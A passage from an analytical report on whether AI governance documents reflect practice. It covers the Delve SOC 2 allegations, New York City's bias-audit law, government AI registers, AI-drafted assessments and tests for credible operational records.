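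In March 2026 a dispute about the start-up Delve raised doubts about whether some of these reports had any value. Delve, which two MIT dropouts founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and other audits. It had raised $32 million at a $300 million valuation, according to Corporate Compliance Insights, and claimed more than 1,700 customers.

DeepDelver (2026), an anonymous client of Delve who had compared notes with other clients, alleged in *Delve* that the company wrote auditors' conclusions in advance, gave clients ready-made evidence and sent them to audit firms that signed without real checks. Much of the support for these allegations came from a Delve spreadsheet that was publicly accessible in December and linked to hundreds of clients' reports.

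The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports, of which 259 were Type 2. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes nearly identical wording in 493 of the 494, including the same grammatical errors. The auditor's conclusions were the same in all 259 Type 2 reports, including a sentence with a missing word.

According to DeepDelver, the auditors concluded in all 259 reports that no customer had left the company during the engagement, so nobody could test whether the company deleted departing customers' data. If each company had a 90% chance of keeping every customer for three months, the chance that all 259 did so would be about one in 700 billion. Even if each had a 99% chance, the overall chance would be only about 7%.

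Delve denied all the allegations in its *Response to Misleading Claims*, saying that it issues no audit reports, that independent licensed auditors test the controls, and that clients who use the same set of controls will naturally have similar reports. Using the same controls could explain why the reports describe them in the same words, but not why 259 companies would all have lost no customers.

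Delve's better defence is that the leaked files were drafts, as its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told clients in an email that DeepDelver reproduces. If the auditors then did their own tests and rewrote the conclusions, the final reports would differ from the drafts, so comparing the two would settle much of the argument. But DeepDelver also found drafts that contained conclusions before the clients had described their systems, and an auditor has no good reason to want a conclusion that early.

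DeepDelver also says that Delve's software offered clients finished minutes of board meetings that never took place, ten standard risks for their risk assessment and three made-up security incidents for a practice exercise. A client could accept each with a click. Delve replied that these were draft templates, not evidence, and that customers had to review and change them.

A template is reasonable for a policy, because a policy describes what a company intends and many companies intend similar things. Minutes record an event, so prewritten minutes are false if the company adopting them held no meeting. A form with blanks for the date, attendees and decisions would do no harm. Supplying ten standard risks is a less serious problem, because some risks are common to most software companies, but their presence in a company's assessment proves only that somebody clicked "accept".

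Kaushik later apologised to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* and wrote that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short" of its own standard. Delve removed some audit firms from its network, stopped automated steps that touched auditors' work and offered every active customer a free new audit. It also promised to label templates, including those for board meetings and risk assessments, as starting points only. Kaushik still rejected the accusations and said an attacker had bought the product under false pretences, stolen data and used the data for a smear campaign.

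The start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve, which it had backed, from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). One of the founders called this "parting ways". Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that several well-known clients, including Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced they were moving to rivals.

AICPA, the accountants' professional body, also announced that it was looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance company, which it did not name, and would take action against any members who had broken professional standards. In May it told the accountants who review other firms' work to pay closer attention to SOC 2 reports. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* quotes an AICPA vice-president as saying that some firms rely too heavily on outside platforms. None of these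 steps is a finding that Delve committed fraud.

The allegations concern security reports, but buyers who are shown AI certificates have the same difficulty. Each customer of a Delve client saw only one report, which looked normal on its own. The repetition became visible only when somebody compared hundreds of reports, which no ordinary buyer can do.

A buyer can, however, ask for the evidence behind a report. DeepDelver's company used Delve's software to answer a customer's security questionnaire, and the software filled in about 70% of the answers from the company's policies. Some answers described a penetration test, in which experts try to break into a system, that nobody had carried out. Many buyers never looked further. Others asked for the test report and the latest risk assessment, and the company lost several deals because it had no genuine documents to send. The account is anonymous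 and comes from someone with a grievance, but it also embarrasses the writer's own company, which makes it less likely to be invented.

IANS advises companies to pick five to ten of their own controls at random and check that the evidence exists. A customer could ask to watch a supplier do the same. If a fifth of the controls lack evidence, a random sample of five will include at least one of them about two-thirds of the time, and a sample of ten about 90% of the time. IANS also suggests asking whether the auditor designed the tests and when the auditor first saw the evidence.

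### What audit committees could ask

Directors have a harder task than customers because they have to ask about every system the organisation uses and depend on managers for the answers. *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) can help them. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending in the UK, wrote it for the committees that oversee audit and risk in public bodies. The table condenses the guide's 38 questions, which are grouped under nine headings.

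| Heading | What the committee could ask |
|---|---|
| Innovation | Is there a clear opportunity that fits the organisation's aims and offers value for money? Is it feasible and ethical, with enough good data? |
| Strategy | Does the organisation know what it wants AI for? Does a senior leader understand both the business and the technology? Does someone coordinate the work? |
| Leadership and skills | Do leaders know enough to challenge proposals? Who is accountable, including for AI inside bought products? Are there enough skilled staff? |
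| Data | Do managers know where the data came from, what condition it is in and whether they may lawfully use it? |
| Security | Have staff assessed threats specific to AI? Who protects sensitive data? Are the links to old systems and outside suppliers secure? |
| Pilots | Which systems are on trial, and why? How will the organisation measure success and decide whether to stop, expand or redesign them? |
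| Scaling | Are the plans realistic? Can existing systems and working practices cope? Is there a proper testing programme with the resources to carry it out? |
| Guardrails | Are there written principles on risk appetite and acceptable use? Do measures prevent harmful outputs? Do leaders check that staff meet legal duties in practice? |
| Workforce | How will jobs change? Are there plans for training? Could staff come to rely on AI too much, or could outsiders' use of it add to their workload? |

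A manager could answer all 38 of the original questions with "yes" or "no", so the committee needs to ask follow-up questions, just as a customer with a questionnaire does. If a manager says there is a clear process for stopping a pilot, the committee can ask which pilot the organisation last stopped and what figures led to the decision. The question about legal duties "in practice" is probably the most useful in the guide, since a manager can't answer it by handing over a copy of the policy.

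The National Audit Office also warns about AI that organisations acquire without deciding to buy it. Office software from Microsoft and Google now includes AI by default, and other products use it without people noticing. Pilots can become part of everyday work without proper controls. A committee that sees only the projects managers propose will miss both the built-in AI and the pilots that have moved into routine use.

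The guide covers less of what happens once a system is running. It includes no questions about how many incidents have occurred or which work is overdue. It is only guidance, so a committee that ignores it breaks no rule. In some places, though, directors who ask nothing about a serious risk can be sued.

### Directors' duty of oversight

About two-thirds of America's 500 largest companies are registered in Delaware, so its courts decide much of what American directors owe their shareholders. In 1996 a judge there reviewed a settlement involving the directors of Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after an investigation into payments to doctors who referred patients. In the *Caremark* decision, the judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure important information about compliance reaches them.

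Delaware's Supreme Court later confirmed two ways for directors to breach this duty. They can fail completely to set up a reporting system, or set one up and then consciously ignore its reports. Shareholders have to show bad faith, not just poor judgement. The judge in *Caremark* called the theory possibly the hardest in corporate law to win on, and for years almost every such claim failed.

*Marchand v. Barnhill*, decided in 2019, made directors' duty of oversight look more serious. Blue Bell Creameries made almost nothing but ice cream. In 2015, listeria contaminated its ice cream and three people died. The company recalled all its products, and a shareholder sued the directors.

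The shareholder had used a legal right to inspect company records to obtain the board's minutes. They contained no sign that the board regularly discussed food safety. No committee was responsible for it, and no rule required managers to report on it. Managers had received worrying test results for years, but nothing in the minutes suggested that they had told the board.

Blue Bell replied that it had safety manuals for its staff and that government inspectors visited its factories. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because following regulations in the factory did not show that the directors themselves had made any effort to monitor the company's most important risk. The court allowed the case to proceed, but the parties settled before a trial could test the shareholder's account.

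Boeing's directors later faced a similar case after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people. The board had received some safety information, but mostly when managers chose to provide it. In 2021 the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the claim, reasoning that occasional updates from management did not amount to a system that the board itself had set up.

Minutes and board papers matter in these cases because they are often all that a shareholder can get before suing. In 2025, Delaware narrowed shareholders' inspection rights largely to formal documents such as these. At this early stage, a board that discussed a risk carefully but kept no record may look the same as one that never discussed it.

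Law360's *Operational AI Washing*, by lawyers at Akerman, notes that no final Delaware decision has yet applied *Caremark* to a failure of AI governance. The existing cases suggest that much will depend on how central the AI is to the business. If the company that makes the ranking tool sells nothing else, discrimination by the tool is roughly as central a risk to it as listeria was to Blue Bell. For the employer, hiring software is one risk among many, so a claim against its directors would be much harder to win.

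Reports to the board can also count against its members. If the directors receive a paper that gives the March ratio of 0.60 and do nothing for six months, the paper helps to prove the second kind of breach. Directors who try to avoid this by asking for less information move closer to the first kind, in which they have no reporting system at all.

### A useful board report

A board needs to know which systems the organisation has, which of them are outside the limits it set, and what managers have failed to do about it. It doesn't need to see 40,000 log entries, so the employer's report for April to June could fit on one page.

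| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inventory | 14 AI systems in use; staff found three of them this quarter inside software the employer already had; nine have a current risk assessment |
| Risks above appetite | Age discrimination by the ranking tool: 12 against a limit of 9; the board's exception ends on 14 July |
| Overdue actions | First check on applicants with career breaks: due 1 May, not done; owner: head of recruitment |
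| Incidents | Older applicants ranked too low in March; the fault ran for 29 days before the monthly check found it; 25 people invited to a second review, 11 accepted |
| Systems stopped | Ranking tool paused from 1 to 15 April; staff chatbot withdrawn in May after wrong answers about sick pay |

The inventory helps directors interpret the other rows. Only one risk is recorded as above the limit, but five of the 14 systems have no current assessment, so nobody knows whether their risks are above it too.

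If the row for incidents is empty, managers should add how many checks were due and how many they carried out, so directors can tell a good quarter from one with few checks. The time taken to find a fault is also worth reporting, because a fall from 29 days to five would show that monitoring had improved even if the number of faults stayed the same.

Managers probably find it hardest to make the overdue actions look better than they are. A risk score depends on judgement, but a check due on 1 May was either done by then or it wasn't. Managers could still hide a delay by moving the deadline, so the report should also give the original date.

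An empty list of stopped AI systems should worry directors more than a long one. An organisation that has run dozens of systems for three years without pausing any may have nobody who is able to pause them.

The minutes should record what the directors did with the report. "The board noted the AI report" shows only that the directors received it. Minutes are much better evidence of oversight if they record that the board asked why the check on career breaks was late, refused to extend the exception and gave the head of recruitment until 31 July. The directors then also know what to look for in the next report.

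## Whether required documents reflect practice

Regulators, customers and directors judge an organisation's practice largely from documents the organisation wrote itself. Several scholars have argued that, as a predictable result, a duty to document produces documents and little else. Their combined argument has three premises.

1. People who check organisations see mostly documents.
2. Documents cost less than changes in practice.
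3. Organisations therefore supply documents, and checkers accept them as compliance.

Michael Power's work on auditing, Ari Waldman's on privacy law and Lauren Edelman's on discrimination law each support one premise of this argument more than the others. No single author makes the argument in quite this form.

### The argument and its weak points

Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1999) that people expect more from audits than auditors can deliver. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), he describes how organisations respond by reshaping themselves to be easy to inspect. They build control systems and reports for the auditor to examine. An auditor of the invented employer might judge its procedure for reviewing rankings excellent without looking at any rankings.

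But auditors can check more than the procedure. They can repeat a control themselves, and an inspector can run the same applications through two versions of a tool. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power also lists three weaknesses that critics found in his thesis: he concentrated on the UK, tended to pick cases where auditing had already had the effects he described, and did not explain how those effects persist. The choice of cases matters most here, because someone who studies only failed audits will conclude that audits fail in general.

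Power (2019) also concedes that accounting for a value can strengthen it by making it visible and giving people something to act on. The employer's promise to use AI "fairly" did not help older applicants until someone counted how many of them the tool passed.

Waldman, an American law professor, argued in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) that companies have reduced privacy law to paperwork. In his account, they appoint officers, complete checklists and buy software from vendors who promise compliance, while engineers design products much as before. Carrying out a policy can take far more time than writing it. A lawyer could write the employer's AI policy in a day, but recruiters need about 670 hours a year to do the reviews it requires.

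Writing a document usually takes less effort than changing practice, but the difference shrinks when the document has to contain facts. A convincing false log of 20,000 reviews has to match the tool's own log, the recruiters' working hours and the emails to applicants, and inventing it may be fraud. Changing practice can also take little effort. The software company fixed most of the March fault by deleting three words from a prompt.

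In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman describes how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination but gave little detail on how to prevent it. Employers created equal-opportunity policies, offices and complaint procedures. Managers came to regard these as compliance, and in time judges did too, often without asking whether the measures prevented discrimination. If a complaint procedure is enough to satisfy a court, the employer has less reason to find out why people complain.

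Edelman accepted that such structures sometimes bring real change, and there is good evidence that they can. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, followed 708 American workplaces over three decades. Workplaces that made particular people responsible for diversity, such as a committee or a full-time member of staff, later had more women and Black people in management. Diversity training had much less effect. An office that a company sets up for show may employ someone who takes the job seriously, and Selbst hopes for roughly the same from impact assessments.

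### New York City's bias audits

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers who use an automated tool to choose candidates for jobs or promotions to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The council passed the bill in November 2021, and it became law without the mayor's signature and took effect in July 2023.

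The auditor compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio, much as the employer did in its March check. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and comply. It also leaves out age, so the March fault, with its ratio of 0.60 for applicants over 50, would not have appeared in a New York bias audit.

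The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties. The law probably applies if the hypothetical employer's New York recruiters mostly follow the ranking, but it doesn't if they treat the ranking as one of several equally weighted factors. The employer decides which description fits its recruiters, and nobody checks that decision in advance.

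### What students found in 2023

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for the required documents as job seekers would, a few months after the law took effect. The search covered 391 employers, and students had up to 30 minutes for each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City.

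These numbers are very low, but they don't measure the rate of lawbreaking. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing document, and only some involve a breach.

| Why nobody can find the document | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it decided wrongly |
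| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It sends the notice to candidates by email or post | No, though it must still publish the audit summary |
| It has published the document somewhere obscure | Perhaps, because the summary must be easy to find |

A lawyer could dispute parts of the legal interpretation in the table's right-hand column. An outsider usually can't tell the rows apart anyway. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can count the employers that comply but not those that fail to. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

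Only nine of the 386 published measurements were impact ratios below the four-fifths limit of 0.8. Yet in interviews for a companion study, people at audit firms said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report with two low ratios before the students began their search.

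An employer could have a sound financial reason not to publish its results. Fines reach $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing one, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. A published ratio of 0.6 would be valuable evidence for the plaintiffs.

This counts against the second premise. If publishing documents always took little effort and carried little risk, New York's employers would have published hundreds of them. They seem to have withheld some because they contained figures that somebody could use.

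### What the published audits contain

In a larger study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined the contents of bias audit reports. They spent hundreds of hours looking for every bias audit that employers, software companies and auditors had published by early November 2024, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They counted the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit.

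Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Wright and colleagues found that nine of 386 ratios were that low. These results are closer than they look because one audit can contain 20 or more ratios. If low ratios occurred at random at the rate Wright and colleagues found, about 38% of audits with 20 ratios would include at least one. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found involved race, alone or combined with sex.

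Readers can learn little about an employer from many of the figures it publishes. The law lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Reports published by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same analysis. This repetition may be lawful, unlike the kind that Delve's critics alleged, but it doesn't show an applicant to Pfizer how Pfizer uses the tool. One company might interview everyone who scores above 50, while another interviews only those above 90.

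An auditor may use test data if there is too little real data, as auditors did in 16% of the reports. In some cases the auditor had used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores. Random scores differ between groups only by chance, even if the tool treats real applicants unequally.

Missing data is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and a few audits lacked this information for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range of selection rates each group could have had. The lowest possible rate is the number selected from the group divided by the sum of its known applicants and all the unknown ones. The highest possible rate uses the same divisor but adds the unknown applicants to the number selected.

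Suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and another 20 applicants did not give their sex. The auditor would publish a ratio of 0.90 for women, which leaves out those 20. If all 20 were women, the ratio including them would be 0.75 if the tool rejected them all (45 of 120 women passed) and 1.08 if it passed them all (65 of 120).

With this method, 70% of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8. The test is deliberately extreme, since the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they resemble the known applicants, that share falls to 28%, which is still enough to make a clean result doubtful.

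Some auditors and vendors were much more confident. One auditor stated whether each tool had "passed", even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no tool that this auditor had failed.

Employers also left out facts that the law requires. Most of the audits (86%) did not give the date when the employer first used the tool. The law requires a new audit every year for a tool still in use, but the researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have stopped using their tools, so the missing reports do not prove a breach either.

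### What the city's inspectors missed

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The State Comptroller audited its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department reviewed bias audits from 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations.

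Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication. Both work for DCI Consulting, which carries out such audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement. Nobody has ruled on the potential violations, and one company could account for several of them.

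The department checked only employers that had published audits, because the 32 companies came from lists of such employers made by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. As a result, an employer that ignored the law completely faced less scrutiny than one that tried to follow it and made a mistake.

Besides reviewing documents, the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline and tried to complain about a hiring tool. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Reading the department's complaints procedure would not have revealed this problem. It also undermines the city's main defence, that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, because the department relied mostly on complaints to detect non-compliance.

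The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it gets so few complaints, to look for violations without waiting for a complaint, or to investigate all 17 potential violations.

Nobody has measured whether the law reduced discrimination in hiring. However, one of the 26 employers that replied to Wright and colleagues said that it keeps automated tools out of hiring for its New York City jobs to comply with the law, though it uses them elsewhere. Whether applicants there are better off depends on how fair its recruiters are without the software.

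### Public registers of AI systems

Governments also document their own AI in public registers, which list the systems that agencies use, usually with a short description of each one's purpose and safeguards. Agencies have no competitors, so their registers are a fairer test of whether people document AI honestly when they have less to lose.

*Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compared three yearly editions of the US federal register of AI uses, which grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025. The entries had no permanent identifiers, so the researchers matched them by title and description and checked the doubtful pairs by hand. They linked 1,332 uses across the 2024 and 2025 editions.

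Agencies left fewer required answers blank in 2025, but the government had also dropped some of the most revealing questions. One was whether documentation of a system was available for review, and only 17% of entries in 2024 reported complete documentation. Another was whether the system could act without direct human involvement.

An agency's own classification of a system also determines what the agency must report. Of 272 uses that agencies had classified in 2024 as affecting people's rights or safety, 44 were no longer in the top category a year later, so agencies no longer had to report an impact assessment, monitoring or a route of appeal for them. Sixteen moved to a category that required the agency to give a reason. The other 28 moved to the lowest category, which required no reason, and 18 of those entries gave none.

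Many agencies that did have to explain copied the same text across entries. The Department of Justice used one sentence for all 32 of its entries in the middle category. That sentence may well have been true of every system, but a reader can't tell whether anyone considered the systems separately.

The Department of Veterans Affairs uses a Care Assessment Needs Score for its patients. In 2024 it listed the data behind the score, including diagnoses, medicines and social history, and named race or ethnicity among the features. In 2025 it left those answers blank. Das and colleagues found no sign that the system had changed.

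However, a blank answer does not prove neglect. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet the government's requirements for high-impact AI, so some may not have finished the work when they filled in the 2025 form. After the deadline, Veterans Affairs completed the answers for most of its systems. It moved the rest into categories that did not require answers, which removed those blanks without adding any information.

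Canada published its first federal register of AI systems in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read all 409 entries and coded what departments wrote about data, staff and uncertainty. About a quarter of the entries did not specify the data. Few explained how staff learn to interpret a system's output or what staff do when the output is wrong. Many described error-prone tasks, such as classifying documents, but did not mention errors.

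The researchers had only one edition, so they could not see what had changed. They also studied the descriptions rather than the systems, so staff may have had training that the descriptions left out. Some of the missing information could be in the algorithmic impact assessments that Canadian departments publish separately for automated decisions, but a citizen would have to know to look there.

New York City does not yet have a complete list of its agencies' AI tools. The State Comptroller criticised the agencies' management of AI in 2023. A follow-up published on 27 August 2026 found that the city had only partly carried out each of the three earlier recommendations, according to Smart Cities Dive. The city had started a process for assessing risks but was still developing it in April. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) adds that the assessments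 were voluntary or advisory and that the city relied on agencies to report their own tools. The city replied that its latest annual report included a record number of tools. That could reflect better reporting, more use of AI or both.

Zou (2026), in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*, compared New York State's first AI inventory with contracts and public announcements. Only 13 of about 100 agencies reported any AI that directly affects the public. The motor vehicles department listed software for checking documents but not the facial recognition it has used since 2010. The state lets agencies withhold entries for safety or privacy reasons, so a missing system may have been left out deliberately.

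Zou's method is simple and needs no special access. Contracts and press releases are written for reasons unrelated to the register, so they can reveal what an agency left out of it. The employer's auditor could likewise compare the employer's inventory of AI systems with its software invoices.

The registers are stronger evidence than New York's hiring law that required documents can reveal little about practice. Agencies supplied thousands of entries, many of which contained little information, though this is partly because of poor forms and changing rules. If the government has stopped asking who reviews a system's output, an agency can answer every question honestly without providing that information.

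### When AI writes the assessment

Language models can now draft a risk or impact assessment in minutes, which strengthens the second premise. Copying was already common. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) found that only 14% of model cards mentioned risks, and 96% of those had copied text from a small number of other cards.

RiskRAG proposes using software to draft a model's risk report, drawing on 450,000 model cards and 600 real incidents. In the final study, 115 developers, designers and media professionals used these reports to choose a model for a task, and the reports seemed to make them choose more carefully. This is encouraging for people who read AI-drafted reports, but the study did not test how such reports affect the judgement of the people who sign them.

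Research on essay writing hints that people may not remember what they write with ChatGPT. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues asked 54 people to write short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. The study was small, and a manager accountable for a risk assessment has more reason to read it than a volunteer has to remember an essay.

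Experienced professionals also sign documents they have not checked. The Australian government paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 for a 2025 review of its system for automatically penalising welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published report cited research that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a language model and repaid part of the fee. The government said the recommendations were unaffected.

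The rest of the review may have been sound, but a reader who has found an invented quotation in it has good reason to wonder which other parts nobody checked. That doubt matters because the review's purpose was to give assurance about an automated system.

A signature on an AI-drafted assessment shows that a named person accepted responsibility for it, but not that the person spent time thinking about the system. Before AI drafting, 20 pages of specific detail were at least weak evidence of that thought. The loss matters more for judgements than for facts. A record that a screening tool passed 60 of 500 older applicants is equally good evidence whoever typed it, but the value of a risk register's rating of 2 for the likelihood of age discrimination depends on whether somebody had a reason for choosing it.

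The employer's board could check whether the head of recruitment assessed the risk by asking them to explain the rating of 2 without the document. It could also keep the model's draft alongside the signed version. If the two are identical and the head of recruitment signed four minutes after the model produced the draft, they did little assessment of their own.

### Assessments that changed a decision

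Some assessments have stopped a system. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes Smart Check, which Amsterdam developed to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. The city tested an early version and found that it wrongly flagged migrants more often than other people. The developers adjusted the training data, and the bias shrank. When they tried the new version on live applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often, and the city abandoned the project.

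If the city had only needed to state on a form whether it had tested for bias, Smart Check would have passed after the first repair. The pilot revealed what the earlier test had missed, and the city had decided beforehand that it could end the project based on the pilot's results.

Assessments can also lead a vendor to change its product. SURF, which buys and runs technology for Dutch universities and colleges, completed a data protection impact assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot in December 2024. SURF found four high risks and advised its members not to use the assistant. After Microsoft made changes, SURF reassessed it in September 2025, lowered its rating of the remaining risks to medium and advised caution. SURF could negotiate for a whole country's universities, whereas a single employer with a questionnaire would have had little hope of getting such changes.

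In the UK, a poor impact assessment contributed to a court ruling against a police force's use of live facial recognition. Ed Bridges, a campaigner, sued South Wales Police after its cameras scanned shoppers and protesters in Cardiff. The force had written a data protection impact assessment, but the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that it was deficient. The judges also found that the force had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The force stopped using the software for a time, and resumed after the National Physical Laboratory had tested its accuracy on different groups.

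South Wales Police did roughly what the argument predicts and supplied a document, but the court read it and did not accept it. The judges Edelman described deferred to such documents, so the third premise depends a good deal on who is checking.

All three are single cases, and people tend to write about the dramatic ones. An experiment in India provides stronger evidence. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 factories in Gujarat required to send the regulator a yearly pollution audit. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported that pollution was within the limit when it was not. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely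 that a factory complied, and their factories went on to pollute less.

Both groups had the same duty to produce a document. More honest documents led to cleaner air, presumably because the regulator could now see which factories to pursue. Pollution is easier to measure than fairness, so the effect might be smaller for hiring tools, but the experiment shows that documentation duties can change practice.

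Other changes are harder to attribute to an assessment. Das, Vashistha and colleagues note that the US Department of Homeland Security retired four AI uses in July 2026. One was Hurricane Score, which helped immigration officers decide how strictly to supervise people. Federal rules tell agencies to stop using high-impact AI that does not meet minimum standards, and the deadline for complying had passed three months earlier. The timing is consistent with the department dropping the score because of the rules, but it could equally have done so because the score was expensive or because officers ignored it.

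An assessment that stops an organisation from adopting a bad tool probably leaves less evidence than one that fails to. If a team assesses a tool, dislikes what it finds and never buys it, the tool appears in no register or bias audit, and nobody sues. Researchers who study published documents therefore see only the systems that organisations adopted. An organisation could partly correct this by keeping its assessments of rejected tools, with the date and the reason.

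## What makes an operational record credible

The more likely one of the employer's records is to exist, in exactly this form, if someone managed the risk than if nobody did, the stronger it is as evidence. A register full of moderate scores could exist either way, because filling it in takes an afternoon. The head of recruitment's note of 1 April pausing the ranking tool probably would not exist if nobody had managed the risk. Each test of credibility below helps an outsider estimate this difference in likelihood.

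### Times, names and versions

A record made at the time of a decision is hard to tailor to later events. When a recruiter moved application 18,207 up the ranking on 14 March and gave a reason, nobody knew that the tool had a fault or that anyone would ask about the change. If the employer writes in September, after being sued, that recruiters "carefully reviewed all applications in March", the author knows what the employer needs to prove. A late record still has some value if it shows its true date and the author explains what it is based on.

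A credible record also identifies a specific person and system version. The entry "Recruiter 12 overruled tool version 4.2, prompt version 17" shows an auditor whom to question and what to rerun, while "HR approved the AI system" omits both the person and the version.

Naming the version also lets a reader see when a record has gone out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of frontier developers, in which every finding would state its assumptions and lapse when an important one no longer holds. Under that rule, the findings of a bias test on prompt version 16 would have lapsed on 3 March, when the software company switched to version 17.

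### Gaps and cross-checks

A good record states what it leaves out. The employer's March log does this if it notes that 96 applications arrived by email and never went through the tool. A summary that reads "all applications checked" would hide that gap, even if its author believed it. Someone who lists the gaps has had to look for them, and the reader can then check whether the list is complete.

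Records that different people made for different purposes are hard to falsify together. A review entry is more believable if the tool's log shows the same application open at that time and the rejection email went out afterwards. If the log shows Recruiter 12 reviewing 40 applications on 9 February and payroll records show that recruiter on sick leave that day, at least one record is wrong.

Records that are too similar are also suspicious, as with the near-identical reports in the Delve leak. Real review times vary. One application might take 50 seconds and the next four minutes, so forty reviews of exactly 120 seconds each suggest a timer or a script.

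### Bad news and changed decisions

People rarely invent evidence against themselves, so a record that contains bad news is easier to believe. The employer had no reason to make up a ratio of 0.60. Twelve monthly entries of "no issues found", with no figures, would be much weaker evidence, because anyone could have typed them without running a check.

Results just inside a limit also need to be checked again. The false readings in the Gujarat pollution experiment tended to fall just below the legal standard, according to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The employer, whose risk limit is 9, originally gave age discrimination a residual score of 8. One such score means little, but if 15 of the 20 risks in a register scored 8 or 9, the team may have chosen the scores to fit the limit.

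A risk register in which no score ever rises is weak evidence of risk management, because a team that copied its old scores would produce the same record. Suppose a team rescores 20 risks every quarter, and each of the year's 80 scores has an independent 5% chance of going up because of a new fault, a software update or a change in the law. The chance of a year without a rise is 0.95 to the power 80, or about 1.7%. If the team copies last quarter's scores instead, the chance is 100%, so a year without a rise is about 60 times as likely from a copied register as from a maintained one.

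That figure depends heavily on the 5%. If scores had only a 1% chance of rising each time, a maintained register would stay flat in about 45% of years, so a flat year would be weak evidence of neglect. Risks also tend to rise together, which makes flat years more common than calculated here. An employer with one stable tool could maintain its register and still have a flat one, but a company that releases a new model every few months would struggle to explain a flat register.

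The same reasoning applies to launches. If an honest review would delay one launch in five, the chance of 12 launches in a row without a delay is about 7%. A well-run company might find most problems before the formal review, so a reader should also look for launches that the company changed, such as by removing a feature or starting with a smaller group of users.

The best evidence that an assessment mattered is a decision that changed because of it. The employer's record of restarting the tool only after a retest and a new assessment is evidence of this kind. A committee's approval of a launch an hour after receiving a 60-page assessment is not. A company could delay a minor product for a week to create a good example, so how much the company lost from the delay also matters.

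Finally, a record is more credible if someone independent has checked it. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on audit evidence, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from internal sources alone. The employer's record is therefore stronger if an outside specialist reruns the March applications and gets the same ratio. It is not strengthened by a statement from the head of recruitment that the recruiters' reviews are thorough, because the head of recruitment is responsible for the risk. The outsider also needs relevant knowledge, since an independent accountant who can't read a prompt's change history would add little.

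### A proposal for internal audit at AI companies

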